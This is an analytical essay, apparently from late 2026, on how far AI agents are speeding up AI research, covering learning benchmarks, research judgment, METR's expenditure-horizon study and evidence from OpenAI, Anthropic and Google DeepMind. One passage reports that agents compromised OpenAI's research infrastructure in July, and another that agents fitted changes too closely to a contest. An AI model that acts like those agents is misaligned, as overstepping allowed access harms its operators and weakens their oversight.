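Measuring learning requires comparing an experienced agent with the same agent starting fresh. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in six domains. In one, an agent answered 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic labels, which changed halfway through. The gain is the improvement from experience divided by the largest improvement possible. An agent that scored 40 out of 100 when fresh and 55 with experience would have a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

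The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with all its earlier work left in the context window, had a gain of 25.4%. With a notepad instead, the same model had a gain of 18.2%. Agents often stuck to early mistakes even after feedback showed they were wrong. Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes the weights, so the results show the limits of context and notes rather than of learning in general.

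The *Continual Learning Exam* lacks a comparison with fresh agents, so its low scores are harder to interpret. Each of its 120 tasks consists of five assignments in the same professional role, and an agent must pass each one to reach the next. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, finished only 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try at each assignment. But an agent that learned nothing and had a 75% chance of passing each assignment would finish about 24% of the tasks (0.75⁵).

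Qin, Deng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about research in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026). They gave five agents series of three to five related machine learning problems, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks, with 30 minutes for each problem. In one condition, the agent kept its session and files from one problem to the next. In the other, it started fresh each time.

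Qin and colleagues measured speed and quality together by averaging each agent's best score so far over the half hour. An agent that found an 80-point solution after 3 minutes and never improved it would get 72, while one that took 12 minutes to find it would get 48. Experience raised all five agents' results on this measure, by 3 to 21 points.

Experience made much less difference to the final results than to the early ones. A quarter of the way through, the experienced agents were ahead by 24 points on average, but by the end their lead was 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 finished clearly better with experience, while the two strongest models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, finished slightly worse. The experienced agents led early because their first working solution came sooner or was better. When Qin and colleagues removed both effects, no agent had an advantage left, so experience had not made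 the agents better at improving on their first solution.

Written lessons did not help reliably either. In a separate test, agents started each forecasting problem with cards they had written earlier, which recorded findings, the evidence for them and when they applied. Three of the four models tested got about the same final results with relevant cards as with cards from unrelated problems, and the fourth, GPT-5.6-Sol, did worse with the relevant ones. Some very specific cards led Sonnet to stick with a weaker type of forecasting model.

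Patel is right that agents are still poor at learning from experience. But the strongest models did just as well on these problems without any experience to learn from, which fits Greenblatt's view that something else usually limits them. Qin and colleagues ran most of the comparisons only once, and half an hour is very short for a research project. An agent hardly needs to remember a lesson it can rediscover in ten minutes, but rediscovering that a training recipe fails on large models could take weeks and cost millions of dollars.

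Games provide longer tests, and newer models do much better at them. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 took several months to finish *Pokémon Red*, while Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a remake of it, in about 50 hours. Anthropic reported that keeping notes improved Fable 5's play in *Slay the Spire*, a card game, about three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. Advice about both games is widely available online, so the models may have learned some of it in training. In the newer *Slay the Spire 2*, agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty but none of 21 runs two levels higher, even with software built for the game. Planned Obsolescence rates this performance well below that of a top player with 50 hours of practice.

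Data Science Dojo describes an informal test in which an Anthropic engineer had models repeatedly modify a training pipeline in sessions of up to eight hours. Fable 5 improved the pipeline about six times as much as Opus 4.7, which found a small gain early and then made only minor adjustments. This was one employee's test of the company's own product, and it did not measure memory between sessions. But if an agent can keep making progress for eight hours within one session, a laboratory can give it substantial experiments before it needs memory that lasts between sessions.

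An insurer has less use for an agent that forgets, because it wants a worker who will still know its customers and rules next year. Insurers could therefore still find agents too forgetful long after laboratories have given them most day-long experiments. A laboratory that wanted agents to run the whole research cycle would have a problem more like the insurer's, because the agents would have to remember lessons from one large training run until the next, months later.

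## Whether agents can judge what is worth researching

An agent that remembered every past training run would still need research judgment, the ability to choose promising questions, interpret ambiguous results and decide what to pursue or drop. Suppose a new training recipe makes a small model slightly better at coding and slightly worse at everything else. A researcher has to decide whether the difference is real, whether it would hold in a larger model, and whether the recipe is worth another month of work. No automatic test can settle these questions, and it may take a year to find out whether the decision was right.

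Solving a stated problem is a different ability, because the statement already settles what to work on and what would count as success.

### Famous proofs and unasked questions

In autumn 2026 AI solved some of the most famous stated problems, so it is hard to argue that models aren't clever enough to do research. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and it compiled within hours, according to *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (Linford, 2026). A draft in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages. OpenAI's proof for the Yang–Mills problem, about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, is 1,147 pages long, according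 to *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also reports solutions to two open problems in the physics of black holes.

Proofs this long depend on many smaller results, and choosing which to attempt takes some judgment. So models can apparently choose sub-questions well when they have a fixed goal and a checker can confirm each step. They may also make up for poor choices by trying an enormous number of things. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the Lean code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, so the original was about 230 times as long as necessary. The extra length is only a hint that models compensate this way, because formal proofs contain a lot of routine detail and Claude found the shorter version within about a week.

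Mathematicians already knew that the Riemann hypothesis mattered, because generations of them had found other results that depend on it. Bernhard Riemann also used research judgment when he tried briefly to prove his conjecture and then put it aside because he didn't need it for the question he was investigating. AI research has few problems that are already so clearly stated and known to be important. A laboratory can state a general goal, such as a more capable model for the same money, but it still has to find the specific questions whose answers would help reach it.

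In METR's November tests, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is part of AI research. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation result would be easier to interpret if we knew how many evaluations designed by people METR's staff would find useful, since researchers also have plenty of bad ideas. Still, it is striking that none of the designs were useful, given that the models came from the same autumn as the proofs.

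Much of the gap probably exists because training works best where software can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that AI capabilities have recently accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, so the proofs are a poor basis for predicting when models will be good at choosing questions.

### Epoch AI tests models on its own work

Epoch AI's staff regularly plan research projects, analyse data and write up the results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested whether six models could do such tasks for them. Graders checked the output by hand against a list of what they would require from an employee. A model's score is the share of requirements it meets, and only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand over the task.

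Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score roughly the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. No model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models met the contractor standard for analysing a data centre.

On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. An agent with this bias will have trouble deciding what to drop, however many alternatives it produces.

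*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake GPT-6 Astra made in an earlier round in October. While running a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set their limit on tokens (the units of text that models read and write) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Any researcher might set a limit too low, but a good one would suspect the set-up first if a fifth of the runs came back empty. A laboratory that trusted Astra's finding might have abandoned a good model.

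The finding that no model passed any task understates what models can do, because Epoch AI removes tasks that models have mastered. It dropped a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. The October round had 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 65%, so unless the tasks changed between rounds, one update raised Fable's score by 17 points. Some of the failures also matter little to a laboratory. For example, Fable 5.1 put far too much information into a graphic, which would not stop it from improving a training method.

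However, Hong and colleagues suspect that models meet the easier requirements first, so a score of 82% could leave more than 18% of the work undone. In October, models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

These tests are some of the best support for the shared-requirements reply. A consultancy may stop using agents because the agents' reports bury the main finding, or because the agents can't tell a broken spreadsheet from a surprising result. A laboratory would have the same problems with an agent that had to interpret its own experiments.

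### All of a researcher's job, or enough of it

Erdil and Barnett, who expect most of AI's value to come from ordinary jobs, make a more general version of this argument. They say a researcher's job takes much more than abstract reasoning. Researchers also need to pursue goals without step-by-step instructions and keep long projects coherent. Most other skilled jobs need these abilities too, so by the time a system could do all of a researcher's job, it could do most other jobs.

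This assumes that tasks that are similarly hard for people are similarly hard for AI. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to automate three of his own tasks and found something closer to the opposite. Claude Code built a working, though inaccurate, website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. But agents had great trouble copying a finished article from Google Docs into a newsletter. One copied the main text but made up the footnotes. Ho also cites a finding that METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require visual computer use.

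AI research consists largely of code and text, so a system could become good at it while still being a bad office administrator. Models have improved at vision since February, which narrows this gap, but the trial is still a good reason to doubt that research must be among the last jobs to be automated.

A bigger weakness is that AI can speed up research without doing all of a researcher's job. If people still have to do a share h of the work at their usual pace, and AI does the rest instantly, research goes 1/h times as fast. For example, if people do a tenth of the work, research goes ten times as fast.

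Doubling the pace of research may not require much research judgment, since AI could code and run experiments while people continue to choose them. This doubling may already have happened at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment which found that capabilities there were advancing roughly twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Other employers were still finding agents inadequate for most jobs at the time, so Erdil and Barnett's argument can't rule out an early speed-up.

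The argument is more persuasive about later speedups. Going from twice to ten times the normal pace means cutting the human share of the work from a half to a tenth, and much of that last tenth is likely to be judgment. At OpenAI, planning is still a small part of what agents do. Ho adds that the bottleneck moves as AI takes over tasks. For example, if Claude became better than Epoch AI's staff at preparing podcast questions, the hard part would be asking good follow-up questions during the recording. People often discover such bottlenecks only when they reach them, so a list of today's research tasks probably understates how much work will be left for people.

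Erdil and Barnett's argument applies fully to the superhuman AI researcher that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027, which would need excellent research judgment. But a partial speed-up could help produce that judgment sooner. If good judgment were four years away at the normal pace of research, doubling the pace would cut that to two, provided the extra research went into the right problem.

### The expenditure horizon

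In July 2026, METR studied how much agents can achieve when people state the goal but let the agents choose their own experiments. It compared what agents and people accomplish with the same money. An agent's expenditure horizon on a problem is the budget at which the agent makes as much progress as people would. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

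If A(x) is the agent's improvement in per cent after spending x dollars, and c is what people need to spend for each 1% improvement, then the horizon H is where

A(H) = H / c

METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The contest is a small version of a real research problem, and some of its ideas have spread to much larger models.

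To estimate c, METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who had spent about 140 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion. Corrected for the model's tendency to underestimate, this gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. The estimate leaves out much, including the research papers that inspired some of the ideas and hundreds of hours of general thinking, so people's real costs may be considerably higher.

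METR then ran six models as agents, starting from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including rent for 32 chips, and could test its ideas any number of times. METR later repeated the promising measurements more than forty times to see which gains were real.

The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to improve their scores during the run, but the gains were noise and vanished when METR repeated the measurements, so their horizon was $0. The other four made real gains and had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best were Opus 4.8, which made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 worth of human work would have made it about 4% faster.

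An agent that tries many things can easily mistake noise for improvement. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, mostly combinations of the same few settings. If a single timing had a typical random error of 0.3%, a figure chosen for illustration, the best of 650 useless changes would look about 0.9% faster by luck. Averaging eight timings of each variant would reduce this to about 0.3%, but would take eight times as much computing. An agent can save much of that computing if it can judge which results are worth retesting and which are implausibly good.

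The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas from the two best models good enough to accept, though those ideas accounted for only 50% to 60% of the speed-up. One improved how the program loads its data, and GPT-5.5 found it by studying its own training logs. But most of the changes were adjustments to settings, which the maintainer considered less useful for other models. Some were too closely fitted to the contest, such as stopping the training as soon as the model first reached the target.

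The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human costs. If people have to spend more for each 1% gain, the same gain by an agent is worth more.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR also thinks its set-up wasted money on experiments, and some earlier records already contained improvements that AI had found. The study didn't test people and agents working together, which is how laboratories mostly use them, and the models it tested predate GPT-6 and Fable 5.2. The exact figures therefore matter less than the overall pattern, which was that every agent that made progress improved quickly at first and then much more slowly.

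### Why agents lead on small budgets

Even if an agent can do better than a person with $1,000, running it ten times won't necessarily produce ten times the progress. METR's researchers explain this with a model in which improvements are apples on a tree. Agents pick quickly but can reach only the low branches, while people are slower but can climb.

Suppose people spend $2,500 to pick each apple, however high it is, while an agent spends only $500 per apple but can reach just three. With $1,500, the agent picks all three, while people haven't finished picking one. With $7,500, people also pick three, so $7,500 is the agent's expenditure horizon. With $25,000, people pick ten and the agent still has three. A second copy of the agent doesn't help, because it can reach only the same three apples.

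The best plan is to use the agent first and people afterwards. With $25,000, this yields 12.4 apples, compared with ten from people alone. So agents can beat people on small budgets and in contests that last a few hours, yet add only about a quarter to the output of a larger project.

The model also predicts that agents will do much better on problems that only people have worked on than on those where other agents have already found the easy improvements. A more capable AI model would bring a new burst of progress by finding harder improvements, and then slow down too. In a laboratory that gets a new AI model every few months, these bursts might together look like steady acceleration. Whether this acceleration would continue depends on how much harder the improvements found by each new AI model can be.

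Research judgment is probably a large part of height in this model, though the two aren't the same. One of the contributors METR interviewed mostly looks through a trained model for something odd, such as a group of weights stuck at zero, then forms a hypothesis and tests it. The agents were free to do the same, but after their early gains they mostly kept adjusting settings.

Better agents might remove the limit. If their progress no longer slowed faster than people's, the two curves would never cross and the expenditure horizon would have no meaning. METR notes that if this happened throughout AI research, it would count as automated research by many definitions.

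### Many experiments instead of good ones

Laboratories may not have to wait for agents to develop better judgment, because an agent can also find good ideas by testing many and keeping the few that work. In March 2026, Karpathy left an agent to improve the training of a small language model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together made training roughly 11% more efficient. Karpathy didn't consider this novel research, but the improvements were real, and he had not found them himself.

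Human researchers also fail most of the time. The speedrun contributors spent most of their hours on ideas that didn't work, in one case working for about 20 hours before the first sign of success. So agents don't need perfect judgment to compete, but it matters how many resources each failure uses.

If a researcher's experiments succeed 20% of the time and an agent's succeed 2% of the time, the researcher needs five experiments per success on average and the agent needs 50. At $10 per experiment, the agent's poorer judgment adds $450 to the cost of each success, which would pay for three hours of the researcher's time at $150 an hour. At $1 million per experiment, it adds $45 million.

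Trying many ideas can therefore replace judgment in some parts of AI research but not in others. Making a finished model cheaper to run is a good candidate, since laboratories can test many such changes within minutes. Agents can also shorten experiments by speeding up the training code, as they did in the speedrun, so a laboratory can test more ideas even if many are bad. Over time this might make judgment less important.

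But laboratories have limited computing power for testing research ideas, and agents with poor judgment use a lot of it. In METR's study, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, even though a full test took less than two minutes. The two contributors set 25 records between them, and each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing to do it. A single agent could spend about twice that in five days. An inefficient set-up explains some of the difference, but people also save computing power by thinking about which experiments are worth running.

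A laboratory could ask a second model to pick the most promising ideas to test. This would help if the second model had good judgment, but models that prefer their own output to better human work are not yet reliable judges. If people picked the ideas instead, research could go only as fast as they could read the proposals.

Tests on small models can also mislead, as when a recipe stops working at a larger scale. Some ideas from the speedrun have carried over to larger models. In October 2024 a contributor developed Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights during training, which cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Developers have since used it to train models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more, including Kimi K2. Many of the settings that agents adjusted in METR's study also made the small model train faster, but they would probably be useless in a model that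 large. A laboratory has to determine which improvements will carry over before it pays for a large run, and it can't do that by running more small tests of the same kind.

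## How much AI has sped up research inside the laboratories

An agent with poor research judgment can still speed up a laboratory if people choose the experiments and the agent does the coding. OpenAI and Anthropic both worked roughly this way during 2026, and some public evidence now exists about how much agents have sped up research at both companies and at Google DeepMind. Much of that evidence is about activity, such as how many hours agents run or how much code they write. Timelines depend on how quickly the models improve, and a huge increase in activity can produce a much smaller increase in that speed.

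### Why activity is not progress

Computer engineers have a rule for this, Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. If a share p of some work goes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole goes S times faster, where

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If agents do 60% of the work on a research project ten times faster than people did, the project takes 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46 of its former time, so it goes about 2.2 times faster. Infinitely fast agents would raise this only to 2.5, because people would still need just as long for their 40%. Giving agents more of the work helps far more than making them faster. If they did 90% of it at the same tenfold speed, the project would go 5.3 times faster.

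The law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but researchers change the list when some tasks become faster. An Anthropic researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take more than a day (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). With AI, they try far more ideas. Research gains more than the law predicts if some of the extra experiments turn out well, but gains less if people had good reason to skip them.

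The amount of code that engineers produce is easy to misread as a measure of productivity. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even if engineers wrote equally good code eight times faster, and coding had taken up half of their time, they would do the whole job only about 1.8 times faster. The laboratory as a whole might speed up by less, because an experiment coded in an afternoon may still have to wait for chips.

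### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

At the start of 2026, the typical OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. OpenAI reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and one in ten was using more than $7,000.

Until June, OpenAI's agents ran for fewer total hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August, they ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Running time measures effort rather than results and includes hours spent on dead ends, so this is not the same as having four times as many researchers.

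Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI started counting in January 2025. But the company's computing power grew a lot over the same period, so some of this increase would probably have happened without agents.

The signs are better that agents are taking over work people used to do. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could bring broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also fell, and OpenAI doesn't know of another channel staffed by people that the questions have moved to.

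Agents' success rates on the tasks researchers give them are even more informative. These rates generally rose between January and July, both on tasks that would take a person little time and on longer ones.

Suppose a researcher spends 15 minutes describing a three-hour task and checking the result, and does the task by hand whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds a quarter of the time, each task takes 2.5 hours of the researcher's time on average, so the work goes 1.2 times faster. If it succeeds half the time, each task takes 1.75 hours and the work goes 1.7 times faster. The true gain could be larger, because a failed attempt often produces something useful, or smaller, because the researcher will overlook some mistakes.

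OpenAI's measured success rates are rough because the company used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and left out tasks with unclear outcomes. The mix of tasks was also changing. Researchers hand over harder work as agents improve, which lowers the success rate, but they also learn which tasks to keep for themselves, which raises it.

In the six months before the September report, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI's agents mostly carried out plans made by people, and carrying out those plans faster can speed up research only until planning becomes the slow part.

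Agents have also delayed work at OpenAI. In July the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Estimates of the time agents save a laboratory should subtract such delays.

OpenAI gives no figure for how much faster its models are improving. It says that agents are meaningfully accelerating research, but that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as the figures for usage and code. Any effect would also be hard to see in an annual trend this early. If agents made research 50% faster for only the last three months of a year, the year's total progress would rise by 12.5%.

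### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

To measure progress itself, METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks between mid-August and late October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not test the unreleased models. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

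Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old pace.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

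That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choices METR had to make in the analysis, such as which models to include and how hard to assume the benchmark tasks are. A rise from 90% to 95% on a test is a small improvement if the remaining questions are slightly harder than the others, but a large one if they are much harder. Depending on such choices, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

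The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading.

A single jump can also look much like a lasting change of pace. Suppose a score rises by 10 points a year, jumps by 10 points because of one discovery, then resumes its earlier pace. Progress seems to have doubled over the first year, including the jump. Over two years it seems only 1.5 times as fast, and the apparent speedup keeps shrinking as the period gets longer.

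Anthropic's public models alone could support this explanation, with Claude Mythos as the jump. Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models make it much harder to defend, because they continue the faster trend. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. But Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later pace look more impressive than it was.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

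METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If the share is exactly 80% and the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic would still be improving its models 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025, though it ruled out faster growth in training compute with some confidence. One of the employees it interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A new training method can also speed up progress without automating research. For example, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

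Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. The computing power that a laboratory uses to test ideas is separate from what it uses to train its final models, so METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule it out as a cause. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, human or artificial, and C is the computing power for research. If C stays the same, doubling the pace of software progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If C doubles too, twice as much labour is enough. Tadepalli reasons that a company whose researchers had become much more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more chips, so some of the credit belongs to the chips.

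Anthropic's incentive to buy chips doesn't show how many it bought, and how to divide the credit between AI and chips depends partly on definitions. If the company bought extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was one of the causes of the purchase. The distinction still matters for what happens next, because if the acceleration needs ever more chips as well as better agents, a laboratory can't continue it with better agents alone.

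### What outsiders can't check

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic used its right to redact it. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other AI developers go faster. It includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks in Anthropic's research. METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to combine it.

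The public index is only part of METR's case, so outsiders have to decide how far to trust METR's judgment about the rest. One reason to trust it is that METR's staff hadn't expected this result, according to Mowshowitz. Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher who disagreed with Patel about learning on the job, had expected research to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times faster this year. Evidence is more persuasive when it changes the minds of people who expected little acceleration than when it confirms their views. The case would be stronger still if a second group could examine the same data, especially for the 80% estimate, because the reasons for it are redacted.

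Anthropic's own statements are broadly consistent with METR's conclusion. In August, Brinsa reports, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version of that document, the company put its central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

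Surveys of staff are much weaker evidence. In October, Anthropic employees used emoji in informal Slack polls to estimate how much the company's best unreleased model sped up their work, and the average answer was about 12 times. METR regarded these polls as very loose evidence.

More formal surveys have had problems too. METR (2026) criticised one in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic later reported that employees felt four times as productive with Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks for basic details of that survey, such as its exact question and how long people spent answering. People are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help. Finishing many small tasks in a day also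 may not bring the next model much closer.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Nearly two years ago, Ajeya Cotra considered the lack of working personal assistants a reason for slightly longer timelines. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calls the Anthropic assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, because she thinks a doubling of progress implies that researchers sped up by far more than a factor of two. She now works at METR, but she had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence.

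She starts from the fact that models improve for two reasons: laboratories train them with more computing power and find better methods. Let c be how much the growth of training compute used to contribute each year, and a how much better methods contributed. If the total doubles while c stays the same, better methods have to contribute

2(a + c) − c = 2a + c

If compute and better methods used to contribute equally, better methods must now contribute three times as much as before. If compute contributed half as much as methods, methods must now contribute 2.5 times as much. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

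Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so the rate of improvement in methods is proportional to the square root of their product. On this assumption, laboratories with the same computing power for experiments need four times the labour to find improvements twice as fast.

Her last step accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. A laboratory that has been moving faster for several months has used up more of the easy improvements, so it needs more labour to keep up its new pace. Cotra therefore estimates that AI is now speeding up Anthropic's researchers by about 10 times, though she considers a substantially higher or lower figure plausible. She compares this to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside.

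She notes that this is close to the 12 times reported in the Slack polls. The agreement is weak evidence, because the employees answered loosely and her estimate depends heavily on its starting point. The table below applies her first two steps to METR's range of estimates. Like the calculation above, it assumes that AI labour caused all of the acceleration and that training compute used to contribute between 50% and 100% as much as better methods did.

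| Overall progress compared with before | Improvement in methods | Labour needed, before allowing for harder ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.15–1.2 times | 1.3–1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6–1.8 times | 2.6–3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.35–2.8 times | 5.5–7.8 times |
| 2.9 times | 3.85–4.8 times | 15–23 times |

Squaring greatly widens the uncertainty. METR's analyses differ by less than a factor of three at the start but by more than a factor of ten at the end. If Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, as Tadepalli suspects, the required labour would be lower in every row.

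If better models speed up research, and faster research soon produces better models, the acceleration compounds. Cotra says that a "naive extrapolation" of this process leads to superintelligence within a year.

A simplified example shows how the date can be so close. Suppose that each year's worth of progress at the old pace doubles the current pace. Anthropic is already at twice the old pace, so it would make that much progress in six months. It would then be at four times the old pace and need only three months for the next doubling, then six weeks, and so on. These periods add up to one year, at which point the pace would become infinite. But if each doubling took twice as much progress as the one before, every doubling would take six months. The pace would still grow extremely fast, but it would not become infinite within a year.

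*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which makes the extrapolation harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz thinks events are several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, in which methods improve three times as fast as normal from January 2027. Still, a laboratory may not notice a bottleneck until reaching it, and Anthropic has redacted METR's discussion of possible bottlenecks.

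The main question is probably whether cheap research labour can make up for whatever remains scarce. If employees really are 12 times faster, but only at 55% of the work that goes into better models, then by Amdahl's law the work as a whole goes twice as fast, which is what METR found. Making employees 100 times faster at the same tasks would raise the overall speedup only to about 2.2 times.

In Cotra's model, if methods and training compute used to contribute equally to progress, employees who are 12 times faster at everything also make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast, while employees who are 100 times faster make it 5.5 times as fast. These figures ignore that ideas get harder to find. The two models fit the current figures about equally well but give very different forecasts for the next year. Cotra's extrapolation holds only if her model is closer to the truth or agents take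 over the remaining 45% of the work fairly soon.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. Its internal index of capabilities had been rising at a steady rate. AI may still have contributed by making up for ideas becoming harder to find.

In an interview published at the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* in The News International.

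The two statements are hard to reconcile, but both could be true. A company can release models more often without improving them faster over the year if each release is a smaller improvement. Google DeepMind's use of agents may also have increased sharply only during 2026, as OpenAI's did, and a trend fitted to a long period would barely show a change in its last few months. Or Kavukcuoglu may have used "recursive self-improvement" loosely, for any case in which AI helps to build its successor. Such help could be a major factor in a laboratory's work well before its capability index began to rise faster.

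A company reporting on risk also has some reason to be reluctant to announce that its research is accelerating, while an executive talking about new products has reason to make progress sound fast. The October report is based on a measured trend and the November remark includes no number, so the report deserves more weight for the period it covers, though it provides little evidence about the weeks afterward.

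### Comparing the three laboratories

OpenAI measured the work of its agents, METR measured the rate at which Anthropic's models improved, and Google DeepMind reported on its own capability index. These are different quantities, so averaging the results would be a mistake.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, AI does a large amount of research work, much of it coding, but people remain heavily involved. The evidence is mixed on whether AI has changed the trend in capabilities. METR found a change at Anthropic, Google DeepMind had not found one in its own models by October, and OpenAI has not published a comparable figure.

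One possible explanation is that Anthropic is ahead in using AI for research. Another is that it had more room to speed up after its slow period. The indexes may also differ in ways that affect the comparison, as METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 from one set of data suggests. Google DeepMind's result is a reason to be careful about applying Anthropic's doubling to the whole industry, but it is weak evidence against Anthropic's own doubling, because METR examined the company's data directly.

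AI has probably sped up research at the leading laboratories, anywhere from slightly to about twofold for well-specified capabilities. The evidence for the upper end comes from one company, so a timeline that depends on it should include a substantial chance that the true speedup is closer to 1.3 times.

### Faster research without broad adoption

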